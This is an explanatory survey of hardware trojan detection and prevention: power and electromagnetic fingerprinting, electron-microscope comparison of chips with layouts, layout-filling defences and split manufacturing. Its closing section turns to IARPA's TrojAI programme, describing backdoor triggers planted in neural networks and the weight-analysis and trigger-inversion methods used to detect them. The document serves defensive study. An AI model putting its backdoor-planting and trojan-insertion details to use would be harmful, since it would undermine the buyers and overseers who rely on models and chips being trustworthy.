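Aarestad, Acharyya and colleagues (2010) tested a related idea on 45 chips made for the purpose, according to UNM. They measured leakage current at four points where power enters the chip. On clean chips, the currents at any two points rise and fall together, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. A trojan draws more current from the closest point, which moves the chip off the line. The researchers imitated trojans at nine positions and ten strengths, and used the same chips with the imitations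 switched off as the clean standard. They detected more trojans after correcting for differences in electrical resistance, which required special calibration circuits on every chip.

Vaikuntapu, Sahula and Bhargava (2022), in *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection*, apply the same reasoning to delays. For each signal that rarely switches, they pick a path through it and find a second path on the chip with the same number and types of gates. Both paths take longer on a slower chip, but a trojan on the first path delays only that path. If a design has no matching path, its engineers add gates to create one.

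In simulations of standard academic circuits, with variation of up to 20% between chips and 15% within a chip, the method detected all the trojans with under 3% false positives. It assumes that matched paths vary together and that the attacker slowed only one of them. An attacker with the full layout might be able to identify the matched paths and slow both. The method cannot detect a trojan that leaves delays unchanged, and like MERO, it needs the clean netlist.

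Another solution is to average over many chips instead of over parts of one. UNM describes a method by Ismari, Lamech and colleagues (2016) that averages the delay of each path across a set of chips and compares the result with a single simulation. Averaging cancels random variation, but a trojan slows the same path on every chip, so its effect remains. The method needs no golden chip, but it assumes that the simulation is accurate and that all or most of the chips contain the trojan. Fingerprinting is most useful for mixed batches, but this method could miss a few doctored chips in a large clean lot because they would barely change the average.

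### Electromagnetic methods without a reference

Most of these methods still need a trusted design, even when they need no golden chip. Two papers from 2026 try to do without either. For the first, *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) held a 1.5 mm probe near a chip running AES encryption and recorded 500 traces of its electromagnetic emissions, with and without a trojan. The trojan, adapted from Trust-Hub, has no trigger and leaks the encryption key continuously.

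They split each trace into short time windows and calculated the strength of each frequency in each window. For every frequency, they computed a stability score, the average strength divided by its variance across repeated runs. They used a program to group the scores into clusters, with the number of clusters set to best balance a close fit against simplicity. They repeated this with windows of different lengths.

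Their hypothesis is that a clean circuit looks different at different time scales, because short windows capture individual steps of the encryption and long ones blur them together. An always-on trojan should add a steady signal that looks similar at every scale. The measurements fitted this. On the clean circuit, the typical number of clusters was high for short windows and fell as the windows got longer. With the trojan, the number stayed lower throughout, at about three for mid-length windows.

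Their second paper, *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, tested two always-on trojans on an Artix-7 FPGA: another key-leaking one based on the same Trust-Hub design, and a 101-gate ring oscillator. The program could use at most ten clusters, and the researchers recorded how often it reached that limit. It seldom did for the clean circuit, and the number of clusters varied from run to run. For the key-leaking trojan, the number stayed near ten at every window length and varied little. For the ring oscillator, the program also reached the limit often in short windows, but less often in long ones. The pattern remained when they changed the limit to eight or twelve.

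The key-leaking trojan had opposite effects in the two papers. It reduced the number of clusters to about three in the first and raised it close to the maximum of ten in the second. Tahghigh and Salmani interpret both results as signs of a signal that persists across time scales, and the number was steady in both cases. But a tester who had learned from the first paper to look for unusually few clusters would have passed the leaking circuit in the second.

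Instead of using a golden reference, the method therefore assumes that clean circuits in general have emissions that change character with the time scale. So far, the evidence for this comes from one encryption circuit. A clean circuit with a steady, repetitive task might look like one with a trojan, and the researchers recognised the abnormal patterns partly because they had the clean version for comparison. Neither paper gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate. They also don't report a comparison across many chips, so it is still unclear how well the method handles process variation. Both papers leave out trojans that wait for a trigger, the kind that Agrawal and colleagues' fingerprints were meant to catch.

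## Comparing four chips with their design files

A company that designed its own chip can look for a trojan by photographing the finished chip under an electron microscope and comparing the images with the layout it sent to the foundry. This is more direct than measuring power or emissions, and it can find a trojan that never acts during a test. The layout is the golden reference, so the company does not need a chip it already trusts. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) on four complete chips with progressively smaller transistors.

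### Forty changes in 3.4 million cells

A digital chip's layout consists mostly of standard cells, small blocks that designers pick from a library and that each hold a gate or a memory element. Filler cells, which contain no logic, take up the gaps. An attacker who can edit the layout could add a gate by replacing filler with a logic cell, or change what the circuit computes by swapping one logic cell for another of the same size.

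Moos had designed the four chips during doctoral research and had them manufactured. They belong to the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) generations, where the number is roughly the size of the smallest structure the factory can reliably produce. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that nobody could build trojans into the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files. This has the same effect on the comparison, because if the file shows filler where the chip has a logic cell, the chip appears to have gained a cell.

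The red team, which played the attacker, made ten changes at random positions in each file. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the record of the published data by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, lists four changes involving filler, which looked like added cells, and six replaced logic cells. In total, the red team made 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells, or about one in 85,000. A blue team then searched for them without knowing where they were or exactly what to look for. Researchers have since used similar blind tests on people who audit AI models.

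### Photographing a chip from below

A chip's transistors are beneath layers of wiring, so an inspector who starts from the top has to strip the wiring away first. The blue team avoided this by working from the back. They milled and etched away the silicon underneath the cells, then photographed the exposed underside with a scanning electron microscope.

The images show bright round spots against a grey and black background. The spots are vias, vertical connections that link a cell to the wiring above it. Most types of cell have their own arrangement of vias, so an inspector can usually recognise a cell from below without seeing its wiring.

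Each image covers a tiny area. The 65 nm chip needed 4,225 of them, overlapping by a tenth so that software could stitch them together. Imaging took between 23 and 53 hours per chip, and the data for all four chips fill about 300 gigabytes.

The team then had to work out where each cell in the design file appeared in the images. An image taken from the back is a mirror image of the layout, and it may also be rotated. Correcting for this was not enough, because small stitching errors had distorted the rectangular chip into a slight trapezoid. They therefore used a perspective transformation, which moves a point $(x, y)$ in the design to

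$$x' = \frac{ax + by + c}{gx + hy + 1}, \qquad y' = \frac{dx + ey + f}{gx + hy + 1}$$

in the stitched image. This has eight unknowns. Each corner of the chip provides two equations, so locating the four corners is just enough to solve for all eight.

Some misalignment remains even then. To correct it with emsec's *ChipSuite*, the software the team published, an operator checks perhaps every fifth image, notes how far the cell outlines are off, and enters the corrections in a table. The program then estimates the corrections for the other images. Cells sit right next to each other, so a misplaced outline can include vias that belong to a neighbour.

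### Searching cell by cell

Once the outlines fit, the software cuts out a picture of every cell. It looks for added and replaced cells in different ways.

Finding added cells is fairly simple because filler has no vias. The software suppresses noise in each picture that the design file labels as filler, keeps the brightest pixels, and looks for vias, which appear as round spots of the right size with enough contrast. If it finds any, the chip probably has a logic cell where the design has filler.

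The software looks for replaced cells by template matching. It uses a picture of one cell as the template for its type and compares every other cell with the same label against it. Cells that correlate poorly with the template become candidates. Some types look so similar that this comparison fails, so the team added a second version that reduces each picture to a map of its vias and compares the maps.

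The software takes its templates from the chip itself. It uses the design file only to locate each cell and identify which cells should look alike. An attacker who replaced every cell of one type would therefore escape template matching, although a chip with that many changes would probably not work.

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes:

| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False positives | Imaging time |
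|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The software also flagged 517 unmodified cells, so only 37 of the 554 flagged cells, about one in 15, were real changes. On the 65 nm chip, 10 of the 16 flagged cells were real changes, but on the 28 nm chip only 7 of 367 were. Across all four chips, 43% of the flags for added cells were correct, compared with 4% of the flags for replaced cells.

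These shares are low because the changes were so rare, even though the detector wrongly flagged only about one unmodified cell in 6,600. A person can look through a few hundred pictures in a reasonable time, and the software ran for only two to five hours per chip. Dust or debris explains some of the false positives. It affected 161 cells, and Ruhr University Bochum notes that on the 28 nm chip a single speck or hair can cover a whole row.

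The results depend on manual tuning. Under ChipSuite's instructions, the operator starts with a low threshold for each chip and raises it until ordinary cells trigger fewer reviews. The figures therefore show how well the method works after someone has tuned it to a particular set of images, and a new chip would need its own tuning.

### Cells that look the same

The 28 nm images were the noisiest, and the Bochum researchers hoped that a clean room, a microscope designed for chips and better algorithms would let them find the changes they had missed. But they may have missed those changes because two types of cell look the same from below, in which case sharper images wouldn't help.

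Dorschel and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original study, used the same images to separate these explanations. For each type of cell, they aligned 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in a majority of them. This removes most of the noise, because a false spot rarely turns up in the same place on many cells. They then compared the cleaned-up types with each other. If two types have $n_A$ and $n_B$ vias, and $m$ pairs of vias line up, their similarity is

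$$s = \frac{2m}{n_A + n_B}.$$

For instance, two versions of an OR gate had seven and nine vias. Six pairs lined up, giving a similarity of $12/16 = 0.75$, where identical patterns score 1.

The researchers compared only cells with equal width but different functions, since an attacker can easily swap those and benefit from doing so. Average similarity was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28 nm library. Five pairs in the 28 nm library scored 1, as did one pair each at 90 and 40 nm. In most of the closest pairs, one cell computes the opposite of the other.

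So better images would reduce errors but not eliminate the problem. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as transistors shrink, but they are guessing from only four libraries, one of them at 28 nm.

They also built a new detector, which flags a cell if the via pattern of another cell type fits it clearly better than the pattern of its labeled type. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original software missed, and cut false positives among replaced cells at 28 nm from 343 to 91. But at 65 nm it produced more than 5,000 false positives, compared with 6 for template matching, because it classified bright flaws in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods, since the two fail for different reasons. They developed the new detector on the same images they tested it on, so its detection of all 24 cells is weaker evidence than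 the same result in a blind test would be.

That score also depends on the red team having picked its changes at random, whereas a knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that look alike. Using a processor design that they did not manufacture, Dorschel and colleagues showed that a few such swaps are enough to defeat an important security check. When they treated every cell in the five identical 28 nm pairs as if it had been swapped for its counterpart, their detector missed a very large share of the swaps.

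A designer can prevent this by leaving the confusable cells out of the design. An attacker could still insert one, but the layout would no longer contain a similar-looking cell that it could be mistaken for. In the 28 nm processor, excluding nine types of cell increased the area by only 0.013% and power use by only 0.022%. The designer has to do this before manufacturing, so it does not help with existing chips.

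### What one inspected chip proves

Preparing a chip for the microscope destroys it, so the buyer cannot use a chip that has passed inspection. Dorschel and colleagues mention two ways to image a chip without damaging it: X-ray imaging, which needs a particle accelerator, and infrared imaging, which has limited resolution.

Inspecting one chip is enough if the foundry altered the masks for the whole batch, but if someone mixed doctored chips into a shipment, the inspector has to be lucky. When a share $p$ of a large shipment is bad and the buyer inspects $n$ chips at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad chip is

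$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If 1% of chips are bad, a sample of five has only a 4.9% chance of including a bad one. Raising that chance to 95% would require a sample of 299 chips. At 23 hours per chip, the fastest rate in the study, imaging them would take more than nine months of continuous microscope time. Power fingerprints are one way to avoid imaging so many chips.

Comparison also requires a trusted design file, which most buyers of catalogue parts lack, and it cannot find a trojan that was already in the design. A company that has the file can keep most of it private. The study's published design files contain only the outline of each cell and an anonymised label, and the software reproduces the study's results from them. An outside laboratory could therefore inspect the chip without learning how the circuit works.

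The third limitation is that an inspector can find changes only in the layers that the images show. Pictures from the back show the cells but not the wiring above, so they might miss an attack that reroutes wires between unmodified cells. Optical comparison can also miss changes below the wiring layers. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes trojans made by altering only the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts.

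Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues replied in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that an electron microscope can reveal these changes. They examined a 180 nm chip that used the same principle to stop competitors from copying its circuits. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the chip and leaves its surface positively charged. The dopants affect how easily replacement electrons flow in from the surrounding silicon. Where few arrive, the surface stays more strongly charged, pulls back some of the electrons that the microscope would otherwise detect, and looks darker.

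The differences in brightness were enough to distinguish all four combinations of dopant and underlying silicon. Distinguishing all four takes four times the magnification that a metal layer needs, and therefore up to $4^2 = 16$ times as many images. Sugawara and colleagues showed that the changes are visible, but on a chip with much larger features than any of the four in the Bochum study. Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting consistently good images of this kind across an entire chip would be expensive and difficult.

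### Leaving no room for a trojan

Designers can also try to prevent tampering by filling the layout so tightly that extra gates do not fit. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, December 2024) describes a contest that tested this idea on layouts for a 7 nm process. Fourteen teams registered, and four, with 23 designers in total, passed the qualifying round.

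The teams had to protect six cryptographic circuits. The organisers banned filler and spare cells, because an attacker can delete those without affecting the circuit. Instead, the teams made the layouts smaller, added working components, and moved cells to break up the remaining gaps. The new layouts still had to function correctly, run at the required speed, and follow every manufacturing rule. A red team of three specialists then tried to insert 36 trojans, six for each circuit, each of which would increase the number of cells by less than 0.5%.

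The defences made inserting a trojan much harder, but no team prevented it completely. On one circuit, the winning team eliminated every gap of 20 or more adjacent free sites, which the organisers had defined as exploitable. The red team's two less aggressive methods failed on that layout, but its most aggressive method, which also rearranged the existing circuit to make room, inserted a trojan without breaking any manufacturing rules.

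During the contest, only one of 108 attempts to insert a trojan into the final layouts of the three best teams passed every check, including those on timing. The red team kept working after the contest and raised this to 18 of 108. It estimated that an attacker who repaired the remaining errors by hand could succeed in 84% of cases. The defenders could not respond to the improved methods, so the estimate favours the attacker. But a real foundry would have the same advantage, because it receives the layout after the designers have finished.

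Nobody manufactured these layouts, so the contest does not show how many of the trojans an inspector with a microscope would find. Knechtel and colleagues consider added gates detectable in principle but harder to find as transistors shrink. In the Bochum study, the blue team found all 16 added cells, but false positives in that search rose from none at 90 and 65 nm to 4 at 40 nm and 17 at 28 nm.

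## Split manufacturing: keeping part of the design from the factory

Inspection can find a trojan only after the foundry has made the chip. Split manufacturing is meant to stop the foundry from planting a useful one, by withholding part of the design. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted foundry with older equipment adds the upper layers. The advanced foundry sees every gate and many of the short wires between neighbouring gates, but not the remaining connections, so it should struggle to work out what each gate is for.

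The division is practical because a chip's wiring gets coarser towards the top, so a much older factory can make the top layers. In the 45 nm process that Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri used for their experiments in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (2013), wires repeat every 130 nm in the first (bottom) layer, every 280 nm in the fourth and every 1,600 nm in the tenth.

The designer has to choose which layer to split at. A lower split hides more of the design from the untrusted factory but requires better equipment at the trusted one. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) describes one large test circuit where splitting at the second layer leaves about 80 times as many loose ends as splitting at the eighth. Polla's presentation for the research agency IARPA, *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* (2011), points out that the first wiring layers need equipment as good as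 the transistors do. A customer whose trusted factory had such equipment would have little need for the untrusted one.

### The Trusted Integrated Chips programme

IARPA, which later ran the programme on AI trojans, announced its Trusted Integrated Chips programme in 2011. Insights From Leading Edge's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7* (2013) explains that it did so because the top foundries were abroad or foreign-owned, and the accredited foundries that the US government relied on could not make everything it needed. According to Polla, the agency wanted the performance of the best commercial foundries together with "near 100% assurance" that nobody had added malicious circuitry. Teams were to start with 130 nm chips and reach 22 nm in the third and final phase. Polla expected this to take four years, but the official call for proposals, which SAM Daily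 (2011) reproduced, allowed five.

By October 2013, six teams had designed chips. GlobalFoundries made the transistors and an IBM plant in Burlington made the wiring. Each team then added its own specialised top layer, such as a light-sensing array or optical components. The programme was then moving to 65 nm and planned to move to 28 nm in 2014.

Perez and Pagliarini report that split manufacturing produced almost no faulty chips in three early demonstrations and reduced performance by about 5%. In one, a team built 130 nm memory circuits through GlobalFoundries in Singapore and IBM in Burlington, and ordered conventional versions from GlobalFoundries alone for comparison.

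IARPA does not appear to have published a final evaluation of the programme. Its archived programme page, *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, gives the goal and the contractors and refers readers to Google Scholar for publications. The demonstrations show that two companies can build one working chip between them, but not whether the advanced foundry can guess the wiring it never received.

### Guessing the missing wires

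Rajendran and colleagues argued that the advanced foundry can often infer the missing connections. Design software places connected gates close together because short wires are faster and take up less room. The foundry knows where every gate is, so it can assume that unconnected wire ends near each other probably connect to each other.

They tested this on nine small academic circuits, the ISCAS-85 set, the largest of which has about 3,500 gates. They divided each circuit into two blocks and hid the wires that ran between the blocks or to the chip's inputs and outputs. They then ruled out pairs of loose wire ends that could not work electrically and matched the rest by distance. This recovered 96% of the hidden connections on average, and all of them on the smallest circuit.

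But a thief who recovers most of the connections may still lack a usable design, because a few wrong wires can ruin a circuit. Rajendran and colleagues therefore also compared the outputs of each reconstructed circuit with those of the original. The designer wants half of the output bits to be wrong, because if all of them were wrong, the thief could invert them. For most of the circuits, fewer than 6% were wrong, so the thief had recovered nearly all of each one's function.

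They then tried a defence that swaps a small number of connection points to mislead an attacker who infers connections from distance. The share of correct connections fell only from 96% to 87%, but the share of wrong output bits rose to 42% on average. In one circuit, half of the output bits were wrong even though 85% of the connections were correct.

The bigger doubt about the 96% figure is the size of the circuits. Perez and Pagliarini collected later results on larger ones:

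| Circuit | Gates | Clues used | Hidden connections recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| c17 | 6 | Distance, circuit in two blocks | 100% |
| c7552 | 3,513 | Distance, circuit in two blocks | 94% |
| c7552 | 3,513 | Distance, no blocks | 42% |
| c7552 | 3,513 | Distance plus electrical and timing limits, no blocks | 93% |
| b18 | 94,249 | Distance, no blocks | Under 1% |
| b18 | 94,249 | Distance plus electrical and timing limits, no blocks | 17% |
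| superblue1 | 847,000 | Gate positions | 5.5% |

Distance alone did much worse on c7552 once the circuit was no longer in two blocks, which is how engineers often lay out modern designs. Extra clues made up for this on c7552 but not on b18. For superblue1, machine learning recovered only about 2% of the connections, even when the split was at the fourth or sixth layer, which leaves fewer connections to recover.

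These low figures are only partly reassuring. One method produced a shortlist of partners for each loose end on superblue1, and the right partner was on the list in 82% of cases. An attacker who can get hold of a finished chip is in a much stronger position. In two studies that Perez and Pagliarini describe, researchers used a working chip to check candidate wirings and recovered the correct function of every circuit they tried, including b18. This is a serious problem for chips on open sale, but less so for military or space chips, which an attacker can't easily buy.

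Testing a layout against known attacks also leaves open how it would fare against a better one. Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing*, proposed measuring the clue itself. For any two gates, let $X$ be 1 if they are connected and 0 if they are not, and let $D$ be the distance between them. The measure is the mutual information

$$I(X;D) = H[X] - H[X \mid D],$$

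where $H[X]$ is the attacker's uncertainty about whether the gates are connected and $H[X \mid D]$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attacker knows the distance. If the result is zero, distance is no help at all.

They checked the measure on c7552, with everything above the first wiring layer hidden. As they shuffled more of the gates to random positions, the measure and the share of connections that an attack recovered fell roughly in proportion. Shuffling all the gates gave the best protection, but the overheads sometimes reached 600%. Another method, with lower overheads, groups the gates so that no two in the same group connect directly, then gives each group its own region. Perez and Pagliarini report that this cut recovery on c7552 from 13% to 2%, with overheads of less than 10% in area, power and speed.

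### Stealing a design and planting a trojan

A thief needs nearly the whole design, but someone who wants to plant a trojan may need to find only one gate, such as the one whose output shows whether a password matched. Imeson and colleagues focused on the trojan threat. They assumed that the foundry already has the complete netlist and is trying to find which physical gate in the layout corresponds to the one it wants to alter.

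Perez and Pagliarini object that assuming the foundry has the netlist makes split manufacturing almost pointless, since an insider who leaks the netlist could leak the full layout as well. They have a point about insiders, and such an attacker has nothing left to steal. But they go too far in treating a netlist as equivalent to the whole layout. A netlist does not record where each gate is, so if enough wires are missing from the layout, several physical gates will fit the same netlist entry. Assuming a well-informed attacker is also cautious, because a defence that works against a foundry with the netlist should work against one without it.

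Imeson and colleagues call a design k-secure if the foundry cannot distinguish each gate from at least $k-1$ others. For example, suppose AND gate A feeds inverter B, which feeds AND gate C, which feeds inverter D. The attacker has the netlist for this four-gate chain and wants to alter C, but cannot see how the chain connects to the rest of the chip.

- If the advanced foundry makes all three wires in the chain, it sees that only one AND gate receives a signal from an inverter. That gate must be C, so $k = 1$.
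- If the trusted foundry makes the wire from B to C, the advanced foundry sees two identical pairs, each with an AND gate feeding an inverter. Either AND gate could be C, and the same goes for the inverters, so $k = 2$.
- Hiding the other two wires as well achieves nothing. The foundry can still tell an AND gate from an inverter, and there are only two of each.

An attacker who picks one of $k$ equally likely candidates succeeds with probability $1/k$. The attacker could instead alter all $k$, but this takes a larger trojan, which is easier to find with a microscope or a power measurement.

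The method greatly lengthens a chip's wiring and slows its signals. Imeson's team tried it on ISCAS-85 circuits and on a DES encryption circuit of about 35,000 gates. In the small circuit c432, $k$ reached 48 when the trusted side made every wire, so an attacker would have a 2% chance of being right with a single guess. According to Perez and Pagliarini, the total wire length rose by 477%. In a 2017 paper, Sengupta and colleagues put the method's delay overhead at about 200%, so signals would take roughly three times as long. Long wires also tend to need stronger gates to drive them, which adds area and power.

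The guarantee is also limited to the pattern of connections. If two gates fit the netlist equally well but one sits in a more likely place, the attacker's odds are better than $1/k$. Perez and Pagliarini note that Imeson's team did not test the protected circuits against an attack based on distance. A foundry that only wants chips to fail early does not need to find a particular gate.

Defences against theft do not necessarily prevent targeted trojan insertion. Perez and Pagliarini describe work by Chen and colleagues, who found that an attacker with the netlist could still insert trojans after a designer had swapped connection points as Rajendran's team proposed. Chen's team designed a defence for this case, which reduced their measure of how well an attacker could locate the real gates from 90% to 25% on the benchmark circuit c432, but used 75% more wire.

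### Guarantees from 2019

The first scheme with a formal guarantee against theft came from Sengupta, Nabeel and colleagues (2019), in *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing*. They add extra gates to the circuit, each of which needs a fixed 0 or 1 at one input for the chip to work properly. Together these values form a secret key. The designer scatters the cells that supply the 0s and 1s at random, and the trusted foundry makes all the wires that link them to the extra gates. The positions therefore give no clue about which cell belongs to which gate, and each bit of the key is a coin toss. With $n$ bits, the chance of guessing the whole key is

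$$P = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n.$$

The researchers used 128 bits, which makes $P$ about $3 \times 10^{-39}$.

They ran a leading distance-based attack against circuits with tens of thousands of gates. With the split at the fourth layer, the attack got 51% of the key bits right, no better than chance, and recovered 15% of the ordinary hidden wires. They then assumed an attacker who had recovered every ordinary wire, and tried a million random keys on each circuit. Every key produced a circuit with errors.

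The overheads are far lower than for k-security. With the split at the fourth layer, the chips used 20% more power and were 6% slower, but 10% smaller. The area shrinks because the method removes some of the original logic and uses the key to restore its function. Overheads are higher for small circuits such as c7552, where area rose by 35% and power by 70%.

The proof covers one specific attack. Sengupta and colleagues expect the defense to hold against others because they have removed every clue they know of, which is reasonable but weaker than a proof against all attacks. They also count an attack as successful only if it recovers the circuit's function exactly. When they moved the split up to the sixth layer, the reconstructed circuits got only 25% of output bits wrong on average, so an attacker could learn a good deal about the design without meeting that definition. They also assume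 that the foundry has neither the netlist nor a working chip, and they acknowledge that Imeson's team addressed a different threat. Sengupta's method has low overheads, but it does not protect against a foundry that knows the netlist and is looking for one gate.

Perez and Pagliarini list a later scheme against that threat, from 2019, which aims for k-security by inserting dummy gates and wires. In the four-gate example, a dummy AND gate would give the attacker a third candidate, which hiding more wires could not do. *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) combines split manufacturing with disguised vertical connections in chips that stack several layers of circuitry, and aims to prevent both design theft and trojans.

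### Use in industry

Split manufacturing had early commercial backing. Rajendran and colleagues name the chip company AMD as a proponent, and AMD's engineers patented a version of the idea. But in 2017 a working group of US companies and government bodies concluded that it would not be a practical alternative to trusted foundries in the near future. The group's report, *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), published by the defence industry association NDIA, gives technical and business reasons.

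Each pairing of two foundries is in effect a new manufacturing process. Engineers have to align one factory's layers with the other's, make sure the materials are compatible, and qualify the result for production. Customers also expect ready-made circuit blocks already proven on that process. The working group cites an estimate that the industry spends about $500 million a year developing such blocks for a single foundry company, TSMC. The two foundries would also have to share some of their most closely guarded technical information to fill an unusual kind of order.

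Split manufacturing is also harder when a design includes blocks bought from vendors. A memory block typically uses four or five wiring layers, so a split at a low layer cuts through it. The vendor would have to redesign the block, and Perez and Pagliarini doubt that any vendor will offer split versions soon.

Their survey states that split manufacturing was not part of the chip supply chain in 2020. It is unclear whether any company has adopted it commercially since then, but specialist laboratories have used it. Walraven, Jenkins and colleagues, from Sandia National Laboratories and the manufacturer Novati, describe tracking down defects in a split-foundry chip with eight metal layers. For sensitive government projects, NDIA's working group was more positive about taking sample chips apart and comparing them with the design, at an estimated cost of $100,000 to $500,000.

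### A counterpart for AI training

It is also unclear whether anyone has published a comparable way to divide AI training so that no single party can plant a backdoor. Perez and Pagliarini's survey covers only chips, and Imeson's and Sengupta's teams apply their guarantees only to chips. The analogy between chips and models is weaker here than it is for detection. A chip's full design exists before the foundry starts work, so the designer can withhold some of the wiring, but a model's weights do not exist until somebody has trained it.

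## The TrojAI programme: detectors tested on thousands of models

There is no established way to keep part of a model's training out of the trainer's hands, so a buyer has to examine the finished model. IARPA's TrojAI programme tested on a large scale how well software can do this. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019 and published the final report in January 2026. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), the agency planned a two-year effort and then extended it. Four contractors (the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International) led the teams that wrote detectors. NIST and three other institutions built the models and ran the tests.

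The programme assumed a buyer who has the complete model, including its weights, but did not see how it was trained. IARPA's web page *TrojAI* gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker could train it to label anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

### Sealed tests

For most rounds, the testers trained a collection of clean and backdoored models and split it into three sets. They published one set, with labels, so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept the other two secret, using one to score submissions and the other to check later whether teams had tuned their detectors too closely to the scoring set.

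*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Each team packaged its detector as self-contained software, NIST ran it without network access on the hidden models, and the scores went onto a public leaderboard. NIST did not send the test models to the teams because the programme was meant to produce automatic tools, and people with the models might have worked out by hand which ones had trojans.

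Over the whole programme, the testers produced 19,264 models in 27 datasets, two of which were for removing backdoors rather than detecting them. About half of the models had a backdoor.

| Kind of model | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering questions | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity, such as spotting malware | 6 | 2,568 |
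| Agents that navigate or play simple games | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detection in images | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

Only 1% of the models were large language models, the kind that most buyers now care about.

The triggers varied with the task. In images, they were coloured polygons on a traffic sign or Instagram-style filters. In text, they were words or phrases. One agent had to navigate a grid without stepping on lava, and a cross-shaped pattern of lava squares made it walk into the lava.

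At first the leaderboard ranked teams by cross-entropy. If a detector gives probability $q$ to the correct answer for a model, its penalty is $-\ln q$. The penalty is 0.69 per model for answering 50% every time, and 4.6 for a wrong answer given with 99% confidence. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid large penalties, so the programme switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

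That was reasonable for comparing methods, but a buyer with a single model has nothing to rank it against. In one round, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.89 had a cross-entropy of 0.69, which is no better than giving every model a 50% probability.

### Weight analysis

The teams converged on two families of method. Weight analysis relies on the fact that planting a backdoor changes the weights, and it usually works without running the suspect model:

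1. Collect models known to be clean and models known to have backdoors, all of the same general kind as the suspect.
2. For each layer of each model, compute statistics such as the smallest, largest and average weight. Many teams added singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions.
3. Train a classifier on these statistics to separate the two groups.
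4. Compute the same statistics for the suspect model and let the classifier score it.

The first step takes nearly all the computing time. Once the International Computer Science Institute's team had a classifier, it needed only about 50 minutes to test a whole round of question-answering models.

A method from the University of California San Diego shows why weights can reveal a backdoor. The last layer of an image classifier multiplies a list of features $h_j$, none of them negative, by weights $W_{cj}$ to get a score for each class $c$:

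$$s_c = \sum_j W_{cj} h_j.$$

If a trigger sends every image to one class, that class must accept a much wider range of features than the others, and it tends to have unusually large positive weights. The detector adds up the weights for each class. To test whether one sum is an outlier, it divides the gap between the most extreme sum and its neighbour by the full range. Five classes with sums of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 12 would give $7/10 = 0.7$, while five evenly spaced sums would give 0.25.

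Another approach feeds the weights themselves, instead of the statistics, to a simple linear classifier. The neurons within a layer have no natural order, so two models can do the same thing with their weights in different places, which makes their weights hard to compare. For models trained from scratch, sorting the weights by size first raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a set of digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 on a set of traffic-sign classifiers.

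Sorting made detection worse for models fine-tuned from a public original. For one architecture, it lowered ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, presumably because the neurons were still in their original order and sorting discarded that information. A buyer therefore needs to know something about a model's history to choose the right version of the method.

### Trigger inversion

The second family tries to reconstruct the trigger. A chip tester using MERO has to try many combinations of signals, because a near miss usually produces no response at all. The output of a neural network changes smoothly with its input, so a program can calculate which small change to an image would bring a given wrong answer closer. For an image classifier, the basic procedure is:

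1. Take some clean images and pick a class $t$ that an attacker might have chosen as the target.
2. Start with an arbitrary patch, described by a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that determines where the patch covers the image.
3. Paste the patch onto every image and adjust $p$ and $m$ step by step so that the model assigns the images to class $t$, while keeping the patch small.
4. Repeat this for the other classes.
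5. Flag the model if one class needs an unusually small patch that works on nearly every image.

In symbols, step 3 looks for the $m$ and $p$ that minimise

$$\sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1.$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is a clean image, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The loss $L$ is small when the model answers $t$. The last term penalises large patches using the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its absolute values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

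The search is slow because it has to cover many possible targets. A team led by Purdue University cut the time by between 62% and 99% by working on the most promising class first and switching when another class looked better. Object detectors took even longer to scan, since a trigger might affect any object in the picture. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a round with a limit of 10 minutes. The Purdue team's scanner for object detectors reduced this to a few hundred seconds, partly by dropping unpromising locations early.

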